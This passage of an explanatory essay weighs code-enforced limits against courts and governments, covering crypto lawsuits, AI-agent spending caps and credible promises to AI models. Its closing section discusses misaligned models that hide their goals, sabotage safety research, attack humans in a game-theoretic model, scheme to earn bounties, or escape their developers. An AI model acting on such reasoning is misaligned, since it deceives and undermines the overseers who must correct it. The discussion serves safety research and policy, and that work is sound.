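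The owner of the machine can then use the model but shouldn't be able to copy the weights in readable form or run them without the approved program's filters. Chipmakers already sell processors with this kind of protection, including some for AI, and cloud companies offer it as "confidential computing". Customers mostly use it to keep their data secret from the cloud company. Proposals to use hardware for AI safety go further. A chip might stop working unless its owner regularly renews a license, for example, or be unable to connect to a large group of chips without permission. These limits are still mainly designs and prototypes.

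The most serious weakness is that the person the limit should restrain often has the chip. Researchers with physical access to supposedly protected processors have repeatedly extracted secrets from them. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts have the same weakness.

Even a chip that nobody can open leaves power with its manufacturer. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing keys can certify a false fingerprint, so those keys work much like an upgrade key for every machine that relies on them. The manufacturer also needs a way to repair flaws in the chip's built-in software, and an attacker or a government could use the same route to weaken the limit. Hardware protection can't restrict weights that are already public, because people can run them on chips without it.

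A code-enforced limit, like the lock on Szabo's vending machine, can still be worth having if breaking it costs more than an attacker would gain. But a government that wants a leading AI model may be willing to spend a great deal to break it.

If the company ran its payment program on such a chip, the technician would find it much harder to replace the program or read its secrets, but could still switch the server off. And if the program kept the week's total on an ordinary disk, the technician could restore a copy from before the latest payments, and the agent could spend the same $10,000 again. To prevent this, the program would need a counter that can only go up, stored somewhere the technician can't reset it.

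## Preparing for courts and governments

A counter that nobody can reset would help keep the purchasing agent within its cap, but it can't get money back from a supplier. Suppose the program correctly pays $9,000 for ladders that turn out to be too short for the warehouse, and the supplier refuses a refund. The company can sue, and a judge can order the supplier to repay the money, or let the company collect it from the supplier's bank account, without needing access to the program.

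Courts act on people and property that people control. They can do little against an anonymous thief who alone knows a private key, but a lot against an exchange, a bank or a security council. Blockchain businesses also use the courts. After a theft on October 29, 2026, the exchange Binance said it had obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from courts in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. Such an order can't stop a blockchain from processing a transfer, but it gives law-abiding businesses that receive the coins a strong reason not to pass them on.

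### The lawsuit over Arbitrum's frozen ether

In April 2026, Arbitrum's security council froze 30,766 ether from the KelpDAO theft. Most people in Arbitrum's forum expected the money to go to the victims, but ten days after the freeze, people with no connection to KelpDAO claimed it.

They were families who held three unpaid US court judgments against North Korea, worth more than $877 million before interest. In the best known case, North Korea had abducted a pastor from China and killed him. In 2015, a court awarded two of his relatives $15 million each and another $300 million together. North Korea doesn't pay such judgments, so the families look for North Korean property that a US court can reach. According to Unchained, the families argue that the ether was North Korean property because LayerZero had attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group, and that two US laws let victims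 collect from the assets of states that sponsor terrorism.

Their lawyers used a restraining notice, which under New York procedure lets a creditor forbid whoever holds a debtor's property to transfer it. Ignoring the notice is contempt of court. The recipient is usually a bank, but this one was addressed to Arbitrum DAO, the collective name for holders of Arbitrum's voting token, who have no common office. A federal court in New York let the lawyers serve the notice by posting it on Arbitrum's forum and mailing copies to related legal entities, council members and large token holders. One of the lawyers, Charlie Gerstein, pasted the text into the thread where token holders were discussing the ether's release. Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds* warned that if the ether moved before the court ruled, council members and even voters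 might be personally liable.

Aave LLC, a company affiliated with the lending service that the thieves had used, asked the court to lift the restraint. According to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026), the company argued that "a thief does not own what he steals" and that nobody had proved North Korea's involvement.

The principle is old and sensible but hard to apply here, because the thieves stole rsETH, deposited it as collateral, and borrowed ether against it. Common-law courts often distinguish a thief, who never becomes the owner, from a fraudster, who owns the property until the victim cancels the deal. If a judge saw the loan as fraud, the families would have a better claim. Aave's contracts did not need to distinguish theft from fraud, because they only had to check the recorded value of the collateral.

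On May 8, a week after the notice took effect, the court modified it so that token holders could vote on sending the ether to Aave LLC without breaching it. The Defiant describes the ruling as procedural because it let the voting process continue without deciding whether the families could collect. The vote for release therefore settled where the ether should go, but not who was ultimately entitled to it.

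Unchained points out that the freeze brought the ether within reach of US courts. Before the freeze, a court could have ruled for the families, but the thieves would have ignored the ruling. By taking control of the ether to protect one group of victims, the council also made it available to another group with an older claim.

Anyone who keeps an override power should expect a court to order its use. If any three of a company's managers can together change its payment program, a judge can tell them to block a supplier or release a disputed payment. If nobody can change it, the managers can truthfully say they can't comply, but the judge can still order the company to pay compensation.

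### Was emptying Mango Markets fraud?

In the Arbitrum case, everyone agreed that the people who took the money had no right to it. But Avraham Eisenberg, who emptied the trading and lending service Mango Markets in October 2022, openly claimed a right to the money he took.

Eisenberg controlled two accounts on Mango. One sold the other an enormous number of perpetuals, which are bets on a token's future price. These were bets on Mango's own token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges to drive up its price, much as the Tectonic attacker later did with TONIC. Mango counted the winning account's paper profit as collateral. For example, a trader who bets on 400 million tokens gains $200 million on paper if the price rises by 50 cents, even though nobody could sell that many tokens at that price. Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million of other users' deposits against his gain and withdrew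 the money. The other account had an equally large loss, but he could abandon that account.

He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". He later returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved, which included a promise not to pursue criminal charges. Prosecutors weren't part of the deal, and in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

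In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions, but for different reasons. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place, New York, when Eisenberg had been trading from Puerto Rico. This left the Justice Department to decide whether to charge him again, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes. On wire fraud, the judge acquitted him. (Eisenberg stayed in prison for an unrelated crime.)

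Wire fraud requires a lie or a misleading statement, and the judge found no evidence of one. Mango had no terms of service, and the trial evidence didn't prove that it made users promise to repay. The button was labeled "borrow", but it could equally have been labeled "access collateral". Prosecutors argued that by pressing it, Eisenberg implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge answered that Mango's program measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had given it no false information.

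The judge asked what Eisenberg had represented to Mango and treated the code as evidence about that, so the ruling is narrower than a holding that code is law. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a law firm's analysis, adds that the judge didn't consider Mango's design relevant to the trades on other exchanges. Those trades had to be lawful by the standards of the wider market. A trader therefore can't use one program's rules to excuse what he does to prices on other exchanges.

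Prosecutors appealed the acquittal, and in a brief of December 22, 2025, summarized in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argued that borrowing ordinarily means intending to repay. Mango also told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they had repaid. Prosecutors compared Mango's program to the software banks use to approve loans, and noted that people could change or pause it, and did so after Eisenberg's trades.

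Someone who fools a bank's loan software with a fake payslip has still defrauded the bank. This comparison is persuasive, but a fake payslip is a false statement, whereas the MNGO price was real, and Eisenberg had paid to create it. A sentence on Mango's website requiring borrowers to repay would have made the prosecutors' job much easier.

### A different charge, a different result

In April 2021, Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland, twice took money from Uranium Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange run by smart contracts. After the first attack, Uranium let him keep $386,000 and agreed not to have him prosecuted if he returned the rest. The Record reports that he told a friend, "There was a bug in a smart contract, and I exploited it." On April 28, he used another coding error to take $53.3 million, and Uranium shut down.

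The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which had also prosecuted Eisenberg, charged Spalletta with computer fraud and money laundering. His defense resembled Eisenberg's. In July 2026, he told the judge that he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. At trial in October, his lawyer disputed the computer fraud charge, arguing that the exchange had suffered no actual damage, according to Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*. The jury took about two hours to convict him, Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports.

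The verdict doesn't contradict the Eisenberg acquittal, because Eisenberg's case was about a false statement and this one was about damage. "The code allowed it" may be a good defense against an accusation of lying but a poor one against an accusation of wrecking an exchange. Someone designing a constraint can't predict from the code alone which charge a prosecutor will choose. A project can't promise immunity either, since Uranium's agreement with Spalletta didn't bind the government.

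### Sanctions on a program that nobody owns

The Uranium attacker hid his money with Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, and keep a secret code. They later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving mathematically that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The more people use it, the harder it is to match a withdrawal to a deposit. Some people use it for privacy and others to launder stolen money.

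In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers gave up the power to change its main contracts through a procedure in which more than 1,100 people took part. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, citing North Korean thefts among other crimes. Americans could no longer legally use it, but the contracts kept working for anyone who ignored the ban.

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury. The law the Treasury relied on lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person or organization has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court decided in November 2024 that the immutable contracts weren't property, because nobody can own them. Owning something includes being able to keep other people from using it, and not even the developers could do that with these contracts. The court acknowledged that criminals used Tornado Cash but said updating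 the law was Congress's job. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

The ruling was a limited victory for immutable code. The judges interpreted one law's wording, which Congress can change, and their reasoning doesn't cover contracts that somebody can still alter. The ruling also didn't protect the developers. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

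Prosecutors in New York also considered the business around the contracts. The developers ran a website that made Tornado Cash easy to use, and had set up a network of intermediaries who submitted withdrawals for a fee. Supporters of Roman Storm, one of the developers, reply that he never held anyone's money and couldn't have stopped a thief's deposit. That is a strong defense where the immutable contracts are concerned, but a weaker one for the website, which he could have changed or closed.

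If a company destroys the upgrade key to its agent's payment program, a court might accept that the company can no longer change the code. But the court could still ask why the company gave up that power and why it kept the agent connected after the first illegal purchase.

### When should a court accept the code's result?

Some people want courts to stay out of such disputes. If strangers in different countries agree to let a program divide their money, they may have chosen it because they can't afford a foreign lawsuit or don't trust the local judge. Each can read the code beforehand and know what will happen. A court that reopens the result removes that certainty and favors careless users over careful ones. A program can also protect people when the law doesn't. Someone whose government would seize their bank account for political reasons may still have their ether, even if a court there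 rules that they don't own it.

The lawyer Andrew Hinkes argued against automatically accepting whatever a program does in *The Limits of Code Deference* (2021). It is hard to show that users consented to a program's results, because people who use it through a website have rarely read its code, and most couldn't understand it. Hardly any of The DAO's investors, for example, knew about the flaw in its split function. People who don't use the program may also lose money, like the traders who bought MNGO elsewhere at a manipulated price. An agreement to do something illegal also doesn't become lawful because a computer carries it out.

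Courts don't always side with the people who want to undo a transaction. In April 2017, a fault cut the Singapore exchange Quoine off from outside market prices. A trading firm, B2C2, had programmed its software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each if it couldn't find enough market data, when the normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's system automatically bought ether at that price for customers whose accounts it was closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled that Quoine had broken its contract, because its own terms said that completed orders were irreversible.

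Quoine argued that the trades were an obvious mistake. The law can cancel a contract if one side knew that the other was mistaken, but programs made these trades on both sides, and programs don't know anything. The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, and found that he hadn't set the price to exploit an error he foresaw. One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed and would have asked what an honest trader would think on seeing the trades. Any trader who saw ether selling at 250 times its normal price would have realized that something had gone wrong.

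The majority's test is harder to apply to the purchasing agent. B2C2's programmer had chosen 10 bitcoin as the price, but nobody at the company or the model's developer decides in advance what the agent will offer for a ladder. If the agent accepts a price of $3 because a supplier misplaced a decimal point, a court may have no human intention to examine. Mance's test would still work, since an honest buyer would notice that $3 is too little for a ladder.

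Courts should probably give code the most weight when experienced parties chose it knowingly, its result affects only them, and they agreed in writing that it is final. B2C2 came close to meeting all these conditions. Users of a chatbot that quietly buys things for them would rarely meet any of them.

### Contracts in both code and words

The parties can state in writing how they want the code treated, so that a judge doesn't have to guess. In the 1990s, the programmer Ian Grigg designed the Ricardian contract, a legal document that both people and computers can read. Each related transaction includes a digital fingerprint of the document, so nobody can secretly replace the terms.

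Linking the two texts doesn't settle which one wins. The Law Commission of England and Wales (2021) advised in *Smart Legal Contracts* that parties should say so explicitly. The DAO's terms did that, but they put the code first, which made matters worse once the code had a flaw. The company and its ladder supplier could divide the work more sensibly:

- The program's records are final on how much the company paid and when.
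- The words decide whether a ladder is fit for its purpose. If it isn't, the supplier must refund the price within 30 days, even if the AI judge approved it.
- The company answers for every order the agent places within its $10,000 cap. The supplier can't enforce an order above the cap, because the contract tells it where the agent's authority ends.
- Either side can pause payments for two days, and a named court hears any dispute.

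The third term matters especially for AI agents. Nearly every US state has adopted a law under which an automated system can make a binding contract that no person has reviewed. An agent can't appear in court or pay damages, so somebody else has to. In 2024, Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was responsible for mistakenly promising a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. Without written limits, a supplier could argue that it had good reason to think the purchasing agent was allowed to order $50,000 of shelving.

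Even with these agreements, the supplier may ignore its duty to refund, because nobody will hire a lawyer over one $900 ladder. The program can help by holding back part of each payment until the 30 days are over. If it keeps 20% of the price, the company has $180 to bargain with. But the supplier then has to trust the company not to invent defects, so it still needs at least the possibility of going to court.

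### Governments can add limits and remove them

Suppose a company's AI agent pays suppliers through a program with an immutable list of approved suppliers, and the US government sanctions one of them. The company must stop paying that supplier immediately, and the authorities can fine it even for an accidental violation. But the program will keep approving payments to the supplier, so the company can only disconnect the agent or empty the account. The programmer could have made the program check the government's sanctions list before each payment, but then the government would have some control over what the program does, and the constraint would no longer be purely code-enforced.

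A government may also want a limit removed. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI could not unlock an attacker's iPhone. Its software slowed down repeated guesses at the passcode and could erase the data after ten wrong ones. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write a version of the software without these limits. Only Apple could do this, because the phone accepted only updates with Apple's digital signature.

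Apple refused and challenged the order, arguing that such software would endanger all its customers. Before the court ruled, the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone and dropped the case. The government had tried to make Apple use its signing key, an upgrade key that Apple needed to repair flaws in millions of phones. If Apple hadn't had the key, the order would have been pointless, but the flaw that let the FBI in would have stayed open on every other phone.

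The developer of a hosted AI model is in much the same position as Apple, so a government with the legal authority can order it to add a filter, weaken one or withdraw the model. Customers might not find out. A government would have much less need for an order to loosen a filter if the model's weights were public, because it could change its own copy.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act wouldn't impose binding federal safety standards. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators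 inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

An approval requirement has an advantage over withdrawing a model later, because it applies before anyone outside the developer has a copy. But it also relies on the judgment of regulators, who can be slow or wrong, and a later government can appoint new ones with different priorities. Liability instead lets developers choose their own safeguards and makes them pay if those safeguards fail. That encourages them to use spending caps and other code-enforced limits where these work well, but liability works only if the victim can identify the developer and the developer has enough money to pay.

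If a regulator ordered the developer to withdraw the model behind the purchasing agent, the company's payment program would still work, but nothing would be placing orders. To prepare for that, the company would need an employee who knows the suppliers and has the authority to buy from them.

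## Promises to an AI: whether software can protect it from the people who run it

An order to withdraw the model behind the purchasing agent might matter to the model as well as to the company. Suppose the developer had promised never to delete the model's weights, or had offered to donate $50,000 to a cause of the model's choice if it reported every flaw it knew of in the payment program. Could software make the developer keep either promise when the developer controls the computers the model runs on?

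### Why anyone would make such a promise

Some people would make promises to an AI out of concern for it, though nobody knows whether AI models have experiences or interests that matter morally. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that developers should at least take the easy steps that might help.

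Others hope to get something in return for their promises. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals people don't want, and it may hide this. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines a misaligned model with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. It can sabotage safety research, but it expects the company to replace it soon with a stronger model that may not share its goals. The model might do better by accepting payment to reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and point out security flaws. The main obstacle is that it has little reason to believe the company will pay.

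Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried making a deal with Claude 3 Opus, an older model. They let it object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. According to Transformer, it took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering to let it take its objection to Fish, who works on model welfare. The experiment suggests that offers can influence a model, but not that payment made the difference.

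### Why trade might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a more ambitious case for binding promises. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. They consider misaligned AIs that can plan strategically and are strong enough to threaten people but too weak to be sure of defeating them. Today such an AI would be the property of its developer, who could delete or retrain it at will.

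In the model, each side can either attack, meaning it tries to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The table shows each side's payoff, with the AI's first. It also shows the payoffs if the AI has a legal right against deletion but people can still make it work for them.

| The AI | Humans | AI has no rights | AI has a right against deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attack or exploit the AI | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
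| Attacks | Leave the AI alone | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Doesn't attack | Attack or exploit the AI | 0 / 5,000 | 1,500 / 3,500 |
| Doesn't attack | Leave the AI alone | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AI has no rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking an aggressive one brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

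With the right against deletion, an AI that people exploit gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. But Salib and Goldstein think this peace is fragile. Let *T* be the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent, and *x* the amount the right transfers from humans to the AI. The AI obeys only if *x* > 1,000. Humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if *T* − *x* > 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if *T* > 4,000, so no right of this kind works if *T* is 4,000 or less.

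The right also lacks credibility because humans lose whatever the AI gains from it. They would always be tempted to withdraw the right, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

A contract is more credible because both sides gain from it. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each side gets 3 from a completed trade. Cheating brings 5 if nobody enforces the contract, but only 2 if the victim can sue. One trade is worth very little compared with a successful attack, but an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

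The AI would also need the right to own property, so that nobody could simply take its earnings, and the right to sue people who damaged it. A contract between the two sides not to attack each other would be useless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades are needed, but that is too optimistic. If there is a 99.9% chance after each trade that another will follow, the two sides can expect 1,000 trades, worth a total of 3,000 to each side, so attacking would be worth more. Trading is the better choice only if that chance is above 99.94%.

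Trade also prevents conflict only while people have something to offer. An AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers, because its computing time would be worth more on other work. But Salib and Goldstein accept that a powerful enough AI would have no reason to trade.

Even when trade gives the best outcome, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Peace therefore depends on whether the AI believes people will keep their promises.

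### Money held for the AI

Courts don't enforce contracts for AIs today. In online discussions of AI safety, some people have suggested smart contracts instead, so that humans would be physically unable to break their promises. A reader of Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) suggested having a smart contract hold the money and send it to a fixed account once trusted people confirm that the AI has done its part.

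Code works best when the promise is simple. The developer could lock some ether in an immutable contract that sends it to a named charity on January 1, 2030. The program needs only a date and an address, and the developer can't take the ether back. But the charity may close before 2030, or ether may lose most of its value. The contract could hold dollar-backed tokens instead, but the company that issues them can usually freeze them.

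This contract pays whether or not the model reports any flaws. If payment depends on the model's honesty, somebody has to judge whether it was honest, and a developer that chooses the judges may be able to avoid paying. Redwood Research expects that people will often be unable to judge whether an AI kept its side of a deal until much later, when they have better tools for examining the AI.

The people who run the blockchain could also take the money. By the rough cost test for overrides, $50,000 wouldn't be worth their trouble, but a fund large enough to influence a very capable AI would be much more tempting. If the public feared that AI, seizing its money might even increase trust in the blockchain. A court could order anyone holding the account's key to hand over the money.

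### An account that only the AI controls

To choose how to spend the money later, the AI needs a private key, but the developer can read any key stored in the model's instructions or files. In Filan's *44*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Salib pointed out that the law wouldn't help either, because if OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emptied a future model's cryptocurrency wallet, the coins would by default already belong to him.

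In October 2024, Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, an Ethereum research group, tried to give an AI agent accounts that its developers couldn't enter. They ran the agent's program in a sealed part of a processor. There the program created the key to an Ethereum wallet and took over the password to an account on the social network X, keeping both from the developers. Outsiders could use remote attestation to check which program was running. As a precaution, the program was to return the X account after a week.

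The experiment showed that developers can build a program that keeps a secret from them. This gave outsiders some reason to believe that nobody was typing the agent's posts. But X could still suspend the account or reset its password. The machine's operator could switch it off, and if the only copy of the wallet's key was inside, nobody, including the AI, could reach the ether. The developers also had a lot of influence over how the agent used its accounts, because they had written the program.

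A developer with physical access to the machine may also be able to bypass the processor's protections. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD processors of this kind.

Even perfectly sealed hardware protects only the key. A developer who can retrain the model can change how it spends the money without touching the key. The program could prevent this by accepting only one exact version of the model, but then nobody could correct that version's faults. Sealed hardware can also make an AI harder to supervise. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs broad privacy rights because an AI could use that privacy to develop dangerous abilities unseen.

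### Keeping the model running

A smart contract could pay a hosting company every day for evidence that the model is still running. If the host switches the model off, the contract can stop paying or take a deposit, but it can't turn the model back on. The host may have a good reason, such as a court order, or may simply have found a customer who pays more.

A larger deposit would make shutdown less likely, but a developer that had to forfeit $1 million for switching the model off might also hesitate when the model became dangerous. The contract could make an exception for danger, but somebody would have to decide when the exception applied.

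The parties would also have to define "running", because a host could run the model for one second a day or have it do nothing but count to ten. Each new requirement would rule out only one such trick.

### Keeping the weights

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing it on a public blockchain would be prohibitively expensive, since every computer that keeps the full record would need a copy. It would also let anyone download and alter the model. A contract can instead store a short fingerprint of the weights, but the fingerprint can't be used to recover them if someone deletes the file.

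Storage networks such as Filecoin offer more protection. They pay operators to keep a file, require regular mathematical proofs that the operators still have it, and penalize those who fail to provide them. The developer could pay several operators to keep encrypted copies of the weights. The model would survive if the developer deleted its own copy, as long as the payments continued and someone else had the decryption key. But anyone with the key and a copy could run the model and remove its limits.

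Permanent storage may not be wise in any case. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a template for AI companies from the research organization Forethought, would commit a company to keeping the weights of every model it deploys unless the model asks otherwise. It adds that the company should ideally be able to delete the weights quickly if an AI takeover were imminent. Otherwise, a model might help with the takeover in the hope of being rewarded afterwards. A contract that made deletion impossible would remove this safeguard.

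### Can the AI tell a real contract from a staged one?

Even an unbreakable contract won't influence an AI that doesn't believe in it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control what an AI remembers and observes, and routinely test it in invented situations. An AI that receives a generous offer therefore has good reason to suspect that the offer is another test.

Putting the promise on a blockchain doesn't remove this suspicion. The developer could run a private imitation of Ethereum on one computer, create a contract there holding worthless coins that appear to be worth $50,000, and let the model inspect it. The contract's code would be correct and the balance would match the promise. A person could check the real blockchain from another computer, but the model reaches the outside world only through tools the developer provides.

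Cryptography doesn't solve the problem either. A few trusted people could hold a secret key, and the model could believe only those who proved they had it. But Redwood Research knows of no way for a language model to check such a proof without outside tools, which the company could tamper with.

Readers of Nardo's proposal raised the same objection. Nardo replied that an AI is harder to deceive when it can browse the internet freely or talk to people by video, since the developer would have to fake much more. But David Manheim answered that this freedom also makes the AI harder to monitor, so a developer might have to give up some safety to be believed.

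Redwood Research proposes that companies build a record of honesty, in three ways:

- They would not lie to AIs about deals, or test them with fake offers that closely resemble real ones. They could still use other invented situations.
- They would choose a special piece of text, the "honesty string", and never lie to a model in a conversation that contains it. Software would remove the string from ordinary users' messages so that they couldn't misuse it.
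- They would compensate AIs that suffered harm by helping people, especially if someone had deceived them. A model could then afford to act as if an offer were real.

Forethought's draft develops the second idea. Only designated staff could use the honesty markers, and a compliance officer would review every use and publish a report each quarter. The draft allows false statements between the markers in a few cases, such as safety tests of a model that has learned not to rely on them.

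Code would stop users from adding the markers, but it wouldn't stop the company from putting lies between them. Protection against that depends on the company's staff and reputation. The company would also lose some useful experiments because it could no longer test how a model responds to a fake deal. Both proposals recommend making these commitments publicly and early, because later models may learn about them from discussions on the internet. Forethought thinks that advanced models may be able to tell real discussions from fabricated ones.

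### Relying on people instead

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 survey, helps explain why code can handle so few of these promises. It mainly considers how AIs could make believable commitments to one another. They might inspect each other's workings, ask a more powerful system to vouch for them, or pass trust along a chain of acquaintances. They could also appoint a delegate with different incentives, or build a reputation over many dealings. Finally, they could use a device that carries out the commitment automatically.

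Automatic devices are convincing when they are simple enough for the other side to understand. The survey's example is a Soviet system that could reportedly launch nuclear missiles based on sensor readings. But a simple device can't adapt to events its designers didn't foresee, and unusual weather has contributed to mistaken near-launches. The survey concludes that such devices probably couldn't represent most interesting agreements. They are better suited to threats, which can consist of one trigger and one response.

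An automatic device can handle a promise as simple as "send this ether to that charity in 2030", but "keep the model running unless it becomes dangerous" is too complex. According to the survey, a clever party can also get around a device by arranging its surroundings. For example, a developer could lock money away for a model and then retrain the model to spend it on the developer's own projects.

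Since an AI can't sign a contract, Nardo would have the company sign separate contracts with several people the AI trusts, who would act as its delegates. Each delegate would publicly recommend that the AI cooperate, and the company would pay them if the AI did. The delegates would also promise to spend the money as the AI wished. Courts wouldn't enforce that promise, but each delegate could sue the company if it failed to pay.

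If the AI divides its $50,000 equally among five people who each have a 90% chance of keeping the promise, it still gets $45,000 of spending on average, the same as with one person. But if their decisions are independent, the chance of losing everything falls from 10% to 0.001%. Nardo's examples of suitable people include Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. Nardo later concluded that most of the scheme's credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, not legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

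Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold money for AIs. An AI would then mainly have to trust the trustees instead of the company. The trustees could wait for better evidence about what the AI did, adapt to new circumstances, and refuse to pay for anything harmful. But the law isn't designed to make trustees serve an AI's interests, so the company would have to choose people who cared about the job.

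A company can also make a public commitment. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models, but did not promise to act on them. Claude's constitution allows exceptions to the promise about weights in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement.

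This promise covers the weights better than a blockchain could, because Anthropic has them and can store them cheaply, but it doesn't commit the company to keeping the models running. Anthropic could also change its mind, as it did in February 2026 about its commitment to pause training. Breaking the promise would damage its reputation, but a retired AI has no way to complain. Salib told Filan that reputation works best among people who deal with one another repeatedly, and that in ordinary business it builds on enforcement by the courts.

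### Should anyone make these promises?

Stephen Fowler, another reader of Nardo's proposal, thought research on binding promises could do more harm than good. The same methods could make blackmail more credible, and people are unlikely to outwit a system that excels at manipulation. Fowler also worried that individual researchers would start making their own deals with misaligned AIs, or that people would feel most indebted to the models that pleaded most skillfully. Another reader compared deals to a safety valve, because an AI with a peaceful way to get something it wants has less reason to sabotage its developer or escape.

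The AI might also break its side of the bargain. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a supplement to a book arguing against the creation of superintelligent AI, considers a deal in which people let an AI become vastly more capable and it promises them a share of the universe's resources in return. It argues that the AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. This is a strong objection to any deal in which people give up their power first, but a weaker one to paying a less capable model for work that people have already checked.

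Payment can also reward the wrong behavior. Transformer gives the example of a developer that pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model has schemed against it. The model could earn more by scheming and saving the evidence to hand over. The developer might also retrain a model that confesses or take it out of service, so the payment would have to be worth more to the model than what it loses.

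The most serious objection is that money gives an AI power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to an AI's rights, so that the law would stop protecting its property if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. Redwood Research would likewise let an AI spend its payment however it liked, provided the spending was harmless. An immutable contract can't apply such conditions unless somebody has the power to block a payment, and then the AI has to trust that person. The developer can avoid this problem by naming in advance the charity that will receive its $50,000, but not if the AI is to decide later what the money is for.
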